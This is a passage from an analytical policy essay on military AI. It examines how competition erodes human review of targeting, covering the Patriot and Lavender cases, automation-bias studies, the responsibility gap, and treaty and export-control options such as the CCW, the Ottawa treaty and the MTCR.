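*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, so care slows a team down. The winner's level of care is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone.

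Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader takes more care than 0.3, its rival can overtake it by taking very little care, so the leader stops at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams are less hostile and each thinks losing is only half as bad as a disaster, the leader can raise its care to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40% without any change in either team's technology.

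More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the two teams are as hostile as possible. If neither team knows either skill level, both take full care and there is no disaster. If both teams know both levels, the average risk of disaster is about 42%, because teams that find they are nearly equal know that taking a little less care could decide the race. Intelligence about a rival's capabilities could therefore make states less careful, while evidence about its precautions could reassure them.

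The model fits an all-or-nothing race better than it fits competition over drones. The first army to remove human review does not win everything, and its drones' mistakes mostly harm people nearby. The pressure to skip precautions should therefore be weaker, although a government that expects to lose a war may see little difference between the two situations.

### Speed, and whether this is an arms race

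The political scientist Michael Horowitz explained in *When Speed Kills* (2019) how the fear of reacting too slowly could spread between states. A state worries that an enemy's machines will react faster than its own officers, so it delegates more decisions to machines. Its rival sees the danger and does the same. Neither can tell from outside how much the other has delegated, because the difference is in the software, so each may prepare for the worst. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose quickly has a reason to strike first. Horowitz also recognised that militaries have strong reasons to be wary of weapons they can't control.

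The value of speed varies widely between missions. Ten seconds of human review could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, but they hardly matter for a drone that takes 15 minutes to reach a parked truck, unless the radio link fails. Horowitz's argument is therefore strongest for defences, cyber operations and fights between machines, and weaker for many of the strikes where the choice of target is most contested.

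In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre disputed calling military competition over AI an "arms race". The term normally means that rivals increase military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and he pointed out that military AI took up only a small part of defence budgets. He also thought AI was more like a general-purpose technology, such as computing, than a weapon states could stockpile. But he worried that competition would lead armies to shorten testing and leave people less time to make decisions.

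His budget argument is weaker now that the Pentagon has asked for about 240 times more money for its autonomous warfare group, though Congress has yet to provide most of it. His distinction is still useful because removing an approval step costs very little, so states could race to reduce oversight without the race appearing in any budget.

### An order to go faster

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security. It directs agencies to speed up AI adoption, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and change their buying procedures within 120 days so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified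 networks.

The White House memorandum justifies this partly by saying that competitors have used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but it gives no examples. In the stag hunt, a government that believes its rivals neglect oversight should drop its own review, even if it would prefer that both sides kept theirs.

The order does not tell the Pentagon to do that. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable for following the law. But it never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by stopping a drone after its first mistake.

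Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum gives constitutional rights only token support. Both fairly describe the memorandum's priorities, but its practical effect on weapons depends more on the update to Directive 3000.09, which was due on 3 September, and on whether it keeps the reviews by senior officials.

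### What China says and what it has shown

China is the rival that matters most to American planners, but there is little evidence about how its military oversees AI in practice. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. On that view, a military that kept a person in each decision would eventually lose battles.

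Other Chinese writing is much more cautious. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts who doubted that their military had the data, networks and testing it needed, or that AI was trustworthy enough. These writings were mostly professional debates, so neither study shows what orders Chinese units have.

China's known equipment fits the cautious picture a little better. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists publicly documented systems from 2019 to 2024. Its three Chinese examples, a carrier for drone swarms, an uncrewed patrol ship and a military chatbot, had been demonstrated but not deployed. The same list includes four deployed American systems. China is secretive, so its military may well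 have more than this. It also has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had neither Ukraine's reasons to automate nor its chances to find out what works.

Chinese politics could favor either human oversight or automation. The Communist Party insists on tight control of the armed forces, which is a reason to leave decisions to trusted officers. But a leadership that doubts its officers might prefer machines that follow orders exactly. Given how little is known, the White House's claim about competitors is much easier to support for Russia than for China.

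### Why commanders may want to keep people involved

Armies have selfish reasons to keep human review, and these reasons affect the payoffs in the game between competing states. Commanders plan around what their weapons will do, so a drone that might attack the wrong side of a river is a problem even if it is very effective on average.

AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe brittleness, where performance drops sharply in conditions unlike those in training. A model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A weapon tested only in temperate Europe could do worse in East Asia, even if its training data covered both. They also warn of friendly fire, which kills soldiers and makes the survivors reluctant to rely on the weapon. After an American Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in Iraq in 2003, commanders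 had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, accepting a slower response even though they were in the middle of a war.

Human review can also improve results. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones and 40% of the objects their software would attack are decoys. Without review, 60 drones attack real targets. With review, operators reject the decoys and direct the drones to real targets, but jamming cuts off some drones before anyone can approve an attack. If it cuts off 30, the other 70 attack real targets, 10 more than without review. If operators catch every decoy, review improves results when the share of decoys is larger than the share of drones lost to jamming, and worsens them when it is smaller.

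Real operators miss some decoys, and CSIS reports that recognition software can detect some camouflaged targets that people miss. As the software improves, the military case for human review will weaken. For now, though, the example suggests that competition favours the army that hits more of the right targets, which is not always the one with less oversight. It may be the one whose operators can lock on before the drone reaches the jamming.

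### Looking for a setting in the software

Even if two states would both gain from keeping human review, each needs a way to know whether the other is keeping it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same munition may switch between attacking with and without a person's authorisation. An inspector who saw it on a runway could not tell which mode it would use.

Reading the software would not settle the question either. Methods for interpreting AI models are still immature, and a state would be reluctant to show a rival how its targeting system works, because the rival could then find ways to defeat the system. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures in the meantime.

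Physical evidence can sometimes show that a drone operates without human oversight. Ukrainian technicians inferred the V2U's autonomy from its missing radio parts, since nobody can supervise a drone after launch if it can't receive a signal. But finding a radio doesn't show that anyone uses it to approve attacks.

Staffing could provide another clue. If an army launches 1,000 drones at once and has 20 trained operators, each operator would have to approve targets for 50 drones at a time. A rival could estimate the number of operators from training schools, barracks and captured soldiers, without seeing any code. The estimate would be rough, and less useful if soldiers could learn to approve targets in an afternoon. But in the games, even rough evidence can be useful if it raises confidence above two-thirds or the chance of detection above one-third.

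### What holding back can signal

A state might also try to reassure its rivals through unilateral steps. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is a much larger subject than human review of targets, but a state that promised such review would have a similar problem getting its rivals to believe it.

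A signal is informative if an insincere state would be unlikely to send it. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival intends to keep human review. If 90% of sincere governments would issue a public pledge, and so would 70% of insincere ones, a pledge raises the estimate only to 56%. Suppose instead that the rival trains and pays enough operators to approve every attack its drones could make. If 90% of sincere governments would do this but only 30% of insincere ones, the estimate rises to 75%, which is enough to justify restraint in the stag hunt.

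Patell and Guest also discuss tying one's hands, which means a state arranges things so that it will suffer if it breaks a promise. A law requiring human review would do this to some extent, because a president would have to break it openly, change it or find a way around it. They doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A stronger option is to make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. An arming circuit that needs an operator's code would do that for one drone, but the owner could replace the circuit and the rival might never know.

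Governments also change, so a signal may show what today's leaders want but give little evidence of what their successors will want. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The United States, for example, reversed its UN vote on autonomous weapons within a year of changing presidents. A foreign government would be unwise to treat any American administration's policy on human review as a promise about the next one's.

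Restraint is also easy while the technology is poor. An army that keeps people in charge because its software can't yet tell a tank from a tractor gives up nothing, so its rivals learn little about what it will do once the software improves. They would learn more if the army kept human review even after attacks without it had begun to work better.

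## Can human control stay in the rules but shrink in practice?

An army can keep human review in its rules while leaving the reviewer less and less to do. If a crew once spent five minutes checking a target and now has ten seconds to approve a recommendation, a person is still in the loop, and the army has not had to rewrite a directive or break a promise.

### How practice makes a norm

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argued that armed forces can create norms just by developing, testing and using weapons. Most scholars of norms had studied public debate, in which campaigners persuade governments and diplomats negotiate texts. Those debates produce what Bode and Huelss call fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as human rights. Members of an organisation also follow procedural norms about what works, such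 as acting quickly or obeying the chain of command.

Scholars usually assume that procedures carry out fundamental norms, but Bode and Huelss think procedures can also determine what those norms mean. Suppose governments agree that people must control the use of force, but not how much control is enough. Meanwhile, engineers automate target recognition because missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to identify them unaided. Instructors teach crews to rely on the automation, other navies buy similar equipment, and after 20 years a few seconds of supervision is normal practice for a competent crew. An official who then has to explain what human control requires can point to systems already in service, even though nobody has ever had to argue in public that a few seconds is enough.

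Such practice usually falls well short of customary law, since states rarely say they regard it as a legal matter. But it can make a later ban harder, because campaigners have to oppose something armed forces consider normal. Bode and Huelss see a precedent in American drone strikes, which remained legally disputed while supporters defended them as efficient and safe for American troops. In a 2013 poll, 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on perceived threats. The poll is weak evidence for the theory, because by then Americans were openly arguing about drone strikes.

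### From operator to supervisor

Air defence is a better test, because armed forces automated it decades before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and looks closely at four that had shot down the wrong aircraft: the American Aegis and Patriot, and the Russian-made Buk and Tor-M1.

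They found that crews had moved from controlling these weapons to supervising them. An operator who searches for a target, identifies it and decides whether to fire builds up a picture of the sky in the process, but a supervisor gets the answer without having done that work. The supervisor may have almost nothing to do for hours, then have seconds to judge a classification that the software reached in a way few operators understand. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for years, called reliable supervision of such a system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

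The Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how this can go wrong. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The jet also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. According to the British inquiry, the US Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

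Before the war, the Army was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it cut its crews' training and experience. It already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and that the identification equipment performed poorly in exercises. It kept promising that a technical fix was close instead of preparing crews for these faults. Other people had therefore made most of the decisions that determined whether the lieutenant would catch a mistake.

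Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before certain missile defences fire. Bode and Watts interpret this as covering Patriot, and note that nobody has defined an affirmative decision. Hawley thinks the Army could meet the requirement with "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station".

The other accidents fit this explanation less well. In 1988 Aegis displayed the Iranian airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded it. More trust in the machine might have saved 290 people. The Iranian Tor-M1 crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret its radar and could not reach its headquarters, but seems to have been operating the system manually. Bode and Watts also chose these four systems because they had failed, so the cases can't show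 how often a supervisor prevents a mistake. Their study is good evidence that the operator's job changed, but much weaker evidence that automation made accidents more common.

The Army did tighten control after the 2003 accidents, requiring Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force's controlling authority before firing. So practice can move back towards human control, even during a war. But the new check was at a headquarters, and the crews' own training was much the same as before and only slightly longer. According to Hawley, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to ask permission.

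### Newer weapons, and software that only advises

In her 2025 paper on human control as an emerging norm, Bode finds a similar pattern in loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find something to attack. At least 15 militaries have them. The anti-personnel models she examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A drone that can fly 50 kilometres in any direction could strike anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, roughly three times the size of Luxembourg. The person who launches it may not know where or whom it will strike.

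Most manufacturers say that a person approves or supervises each attack, but many also hint that their drones could attack without one. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the drone to attack autonomously, and STM then said that an operator performs the whole mission. The panel and the company may have been describing different modes of the same drone. Bode worries that armies with a dormant ability to attack autonomously will eventually switch it on, particularly in a war.

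A person using a decision-support system makes the choice, but the software has already narrowed what they consider. Bode therefore describes the decision as shared between people and machines. She concludes that nobody planned the reduced form of human control that states now treat as adequate.

She also thinks governments have been vague about what the human is there to do. The person might be meant to catch errors, stop the weapon in an emergency, slow the decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or take responsibility afterwards. These jobs need different amounts of time and information. Ten seconds may be enough to press a stop button when something has obviously gone wrong, but it isn't enough to check independently who is in a building.

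### When is a habit a norm?

A sceptic could object that none of this is a norm, because a norm requires people to regard a practice as right, or at least acceptable. Nearly all soldiers wear boots, but an army that issued sandals would break no shared standard of conduct. Similarly, navies might automate missile defence because slower crews would die, while regretting the loss of control and hoping to restore it.

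Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, replies that norms both define what is appropriate and make certain conduct seem normal. "Appropriate" can mean functionally suitable as well as morally right, so a standard of efficiency can also be a norm. She accepts that not every practice creates a norm. Whether one does depends on how many states follow it and which ones, and she leaves researchers to determine the outcome case by case.

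This reply is more convincing for permissions than for duties, because commanders only have to accept automated targeting for it to be permitted, while a duty would require them to believe they ought to use it. But the definition is so broad that anything armies find useful could be called a norm, and then no evidence could count against the theory.

A stricter test of whether a practice has become a norm is whether people have to justify departing from it. If automation were only a habit, an army could add a human check with little objection. After 2003, the people who knew Patriot best saw an extra check as taking the weapon out of action, which suggests that rapid automated firing had become the standard by which they judged the alternatives. Secrecy limits how far such a norm can spread, because governments can't accept a practice they don't know about. Some of these norms may therefore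 exist only among armed forces and their suppliers.

### What people do with a few seconds

In an interview for Ruigrok's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), Bode said that a supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds to decide, and asked whether such a person controls the weapon or merely rubber-stamps its output. The answer depends partly on automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Some people never look at the contrary evidence, while others see it and still defer to the machine. More time wouldn't necessarily help those who defer.

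Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow advice on a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

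Participants changed 23% of their answers after getting advice. The advice was wrong half the time, so it would have contradicted about half of their first answers, however skilled they were. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed their answer in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them.

When given AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20% of their answers. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge of AI seem to trust it more than beginners do, but those who know a lot are more careful. Participants were less than two percentage points more likely to switch when they were told the algorithm had undergone extensive testing and training than when they were told these were still under way, which is a surprisingly small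 difference.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so following a well-tested aid would have been sensible. They were also members of the public, and crews who practise recognising aircraft seem likely to do this task differently, although Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to think that military personnel would.

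In an older experiment that measured mistakes more directly, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a flight simulator, some with a computer that alerted them to problems (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). When the computer failed to report a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time. Students without the computer, who had the same instruments, missed only 3%.

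The US Army's research on Patriot is closer to real operations. After the 2003 accidents, Army laboratory researchers concluded that designers had automated functions without enough regard for how people would perform, and criticised a "blind faith in technology". The laboratory also ran training tests meant to secure human control of the system. According to Bode and Watts, the tests did not go as planned and had many of the problems researchers had already identified. The tests never led to significant changes in training.

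### Lavender

One of the most detailed public accounts of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the software was wrong about 10% of the time, but authorised officers to rely on it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

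If the error rate was the same across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 3,700 nor 37,000 is an estimate of deaths.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

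These accounts contradict each other about what the software did. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the system, so his figures remain uncertain. But both accounts of the reviews could be accurate, because the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. A 20-second check might have been enough to complete an internal form without being the independent examination that the army promised.

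### The strikes on Iran

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that the United States used AI to help select targets for its air strikes on Iran in 2026. According to these reports, AI let American forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. Other reports described civilian casualties and increased concern about the software.

These reports are reasonable evidence that AI sped up targeting, but they don't show how well people reviewed the targets. An air force can work quickly because its reviews are superficial, because it has many analysts, or because it prepared its target lists years earlier. Civilians also die in strikes that officers planned carefully without AI. To judge the reviews, an investigator would need to know how long analysts spent on each recommendation, how often they rejected one, and what other evidence they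 consulted.

### Who answers for a mistake?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not have predicted this attack, and may have warned the army that the machine could make such choices. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that armies should not use such weapons. This problem is often called the responsibility gap.

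One reply is that the commander is still responsible, because commanders answer for their own decisions, including a decision to release a weapon. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that if people set limits on an operation and its targets in advance, responsibility remains clear even when nobody oversees the attack itself. The legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit the case very well. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about, and software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

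That works well when the mistake is in the limits. An officer who sends a drone into a crowded town with settings meant for empty desert has plainly done something wrong. It works less well if the officer followed every instruction and the drone failed in a way nobody had found in testing. Under Wood's argument, responsibility then falls on the people who tested and approved the weapon, who may each have done a small part of the job competently.

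Another reply is that the state can owe compensation for its armed forces' violations even if no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, without admitting legal liability. State responsibility can give families some compensation, but a payment eight years after the deaths puts little pressure on the officers choosing the next system.

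Decision-support software creates a different problem. Someone has clearly approved the attack, but the approval may have been almost automatic. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system he or she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the inquiry into the Tornado had stopped at the lieutenant, it would have missed the broad classification criteria and the training that taught crews to trust them. In the Lavender case, the officers who accepted a 10% error rate and set the pace of review arguably had more control than the analyst who spent 20 seconds on a name.

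### Checking the reviewers

An army can't tell whether human review works by counting approvals. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. With invented figures, two reviewers might do this:

| | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct targets rejected by mistake | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Targets approved | 935 | 875 |
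| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 |

The hurried reviewer lets through four times as many mistakes as the other, but their approval rates look fairly similar, at 93.5% and 87.5%. A commander who sees only those rates and the time each reviewer took might well prefer the hurried one.

Testing would show whether reviewers exercise real control. In exercises, the army could include targets it knows are wrong and count how many each reviewer catches. In operations, it could record what evidence reviewers opened, how long they spent on it and whether they ever rejected a target. Investigators could then trace a bad strike to the analyst, the software or the officer who set the pace. The Senate committee's proposals on targeting records and a means of termination would help, although Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in Congress's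 efforts to protect civilians.

A real ability to stop an attack can also be more useful than a nominal power to approve one. A supervisor who understands a drone's weaknesses, can watch it for ten minutes and can call it off has more control than someone who must click "yes" or "no" within ten seconds. Yet the person who clicks is described as "in the loop", which sounds like more control than the supervisor's role "on the loop".

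### What the public objects to

Public opinion could discourage governments from weakening human control, but people seem to care much more about whether a human is present than about how good the human's review is. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five EU members. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

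In every country, people gave the fully autonomous lethal system the lowest rating, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People were more willing to accept AI that identifies targets for future air strikes or suggests attack options during combat. Those who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a whole, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system.

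The survey probably understates opposition to offensive autonomous weapons, because the lethal system in the question was defensive. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where war may have changed people's views. The survey had no question about whether 20 seconds of review is enough. Participants who accepted AI-proposed air strikes may have imagined an analyst studying each one carefully.

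A government could therefore avoid the use that people like least by having a person approve each attack, even if that person has little time to think. Voters might object, but only if they learned how short the reviews were.

### The phrase and the practice

The promise of human control is likely to last in some form, because it is popular and restricts armed forces little while they can decide for themselves how much control is enough. Brief supervision has already lasted for decades in air defence, and navies have a good reason to keep it because missiles are so fast. The promise and the brief supervision will therefore probably both persist in air defence.

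Brief review of recommended targets is newer, and how firmly it becomes established will depend on how long a proper check takes. Suppose an army reviews 1,000 recommendations a day. At 20 seconds each, that is less than a day's work for one analyst. At ten minutes each, it would take 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which a large army could easily provide. If a proper check takes four hours, the army would need 500 analysts, and might not have that many with the right training and languages. Brief review would then be much harder to reverse, especially if commanders were already planning their campaigns around 1,000 targets a day.

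Keeping human control in the rules has some value even when practice falls short. The account of 20-second reviews in Gaza was damaging partly because the Israeli army said that it required independent examination. Critics could hold it to its own rules, but only because intelligence officers had talked to a journalist. When nobody talks, the rules may help such brief reviews continue. A government that openly gave up human control would have to defend that decision, whereas one that keeps a ten-second approval can truthfully say that a person decided.

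## What could change a norm once it has settled?

Governments have overturned normal practices before, and they could do so again if ten-second approvals become normal. They can amend a rule, negotiate a new one in another forum, or keep the wording and interpret it differently. How hard each option is depends mostly on how many governments have to agree.

### Amendments and expiry dates

States designed the CCW so that they could add to it. In 1980 it had three protocols, on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons. Members hold review conferences roughly every five years. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, tightened the mine protocol in 1996 and agreed a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, but have added nothing since.

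The consensus rule explains much of that gap, and both supporters and opponents of strong rules have used it to block proposals. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states opposed it, largely because many governments had already accepted a much stricter ban in the 2008 convention and feared that a weaker one would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable. If each of the CCW's 128 parties were 99% likely to accept a proposal, and decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28%.

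An agreement with an expiry date ends unless governments agree to extend it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. States without nuclear weapons won some promises about disarmament in return, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. New START ended when it reached its expiry date. An expiry date favours whichever side would be content with no agreement, so it is risky to attach one to a restriction that powerful states dislike.

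### Leaving Geneva

The campaign against landmines avoided the consensus rule by leaving the CCW. A CCW review conference had ended on 3 May 1996 with new restrictions on mines but no ban. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) recall "widespread dismay" at the outcome. Both were members of the Red Cross delegation in the later negotiations on the landmine treaty.

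That October, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa with 50 governments as full participants. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference*, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on like-minded states to adopt a ban within a year. A core group of governments worked with campaigners to gather support region by region, and support for a binding ban grew from about fifty governments to over one hundred.

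Delegates met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the treaty's text. They could adopt it by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block it. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and a definition of anti-personnel mines that would let it keep some of those protecting its anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that the definition was among the hardest points to settle, even apart from the American demands. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, 14 months after Axworthy's speech.

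Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same thing, especially if the CCW's experts fail to agree on a text by 2028. Four of the seven states that led the recent push for a binding protocol (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico) were also in the group around Canada. Supporters could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote.

But the governments that want binding rules don't seem ready to leave. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the November conference, so delegates had to talk informally. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared going home with nothing. They could have refused the compromise and announced their own negotiations, as Canada did.

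A treaty on autonomous weapons would also start with a weaker membership than the landmine treaty did. Diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel had joined the United States in resisting binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all signed the landmine treaty in 1997. If they stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, few of its first members would be makers of advanced autonomous weapons.

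The military case for landmines was also easier to attack. In 1996 a group of retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly supported a ban. It is hard to imagine a similar group of Ukrainian or Russian officers calling for a ban on drones that can fly through jamming.

### A treaty without the big armies

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine convention, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) says the landmine convention also inspired the 2008 convention on cluster munitions.

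These are substantial achievements, but the convention could not protect people from the armies of states outside it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and that new mine use and production contributed. Five European states have also left the convention, most recently Poland in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

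A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect countries that don't join it. The landmine convention forbids members to help anyone do what it bans. If the new treaty had a similar clause, an American commander might have to switch off a drone's autonomous mode in a joint operation with a member's forces. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to members would also have a reason to design weapons around a human operator. Both effects would be weak if the members bought few drones and fought mostly beside one another.

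The nuclear ban treaty is a less encouraging precedent. In 2017, 122 governments voted for it at the UN, but none of the nine nuclear powers and no NATO member has joined. It has not required any country to give up a nuclear weapon, though supporters can argue that it adds to the stigma against them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall between the two precedents. More armed forces could join without dismantling anything they own, but the states most likely to use such weapons would have little reason to join.

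### Treating a drone as a fighter jet

A government that can't change a rule may be able to reinterpret it. The United States has done this with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Seven countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members.

The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) apply to Category I, which includes any complete missile or drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Members should rarely approve exports of these. The thresholds date from 1983. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an American working group based the weight on a weapons laboratory's estimate that a new nuclear state's lightest bomb would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. It based the distance on the Korean peninsula, the smallest region where the group expected such missiles to spread.

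The numbers suited the Soviet Scud missiles that worried US officials at the time. Decades later they also covered large drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, which armies wanted mainly for surveillance and conventional strikes. Starting in 2017, the United States proposed relaxing the rules for slower drones and repeatedly revised its proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The other members would not agree.

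In July 2020 the first Trump administration stopped waiting for other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to agree and announced that it would treat selected Category I drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to the more lenient Category II. President Biden kept the policy. In September 2025 the second Trump administration said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

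The regime's text was close to locked in, because even its most powerful member wanted to change it and could not, but the practice changed in only three years. A defence secretary could likewise change how the Pentagon applies "appropriate levels of human judgment" without changing the words. This would be even easier, because no foreign government has a say in what the Pentagon's phrase means.

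Critics expected one reinterpretation to lead to others. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the controls on drones could help justify relaxing them on missiles. He was proved partly right in January 2025, when the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve exports of every kind of Category I system to certain partners but kept the general presumption against such sales.

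CSIS wants the United States to go much further. It argues that the rules outlived the conditions that made them useful, and that refusing to sell large drones helped Turkey and China build their own industries. In February 2022 Ukraine was flying Turkish drones, not American ones. That is a serious drawback, and it shows what can happen when nobody can update the numbers in a rule.

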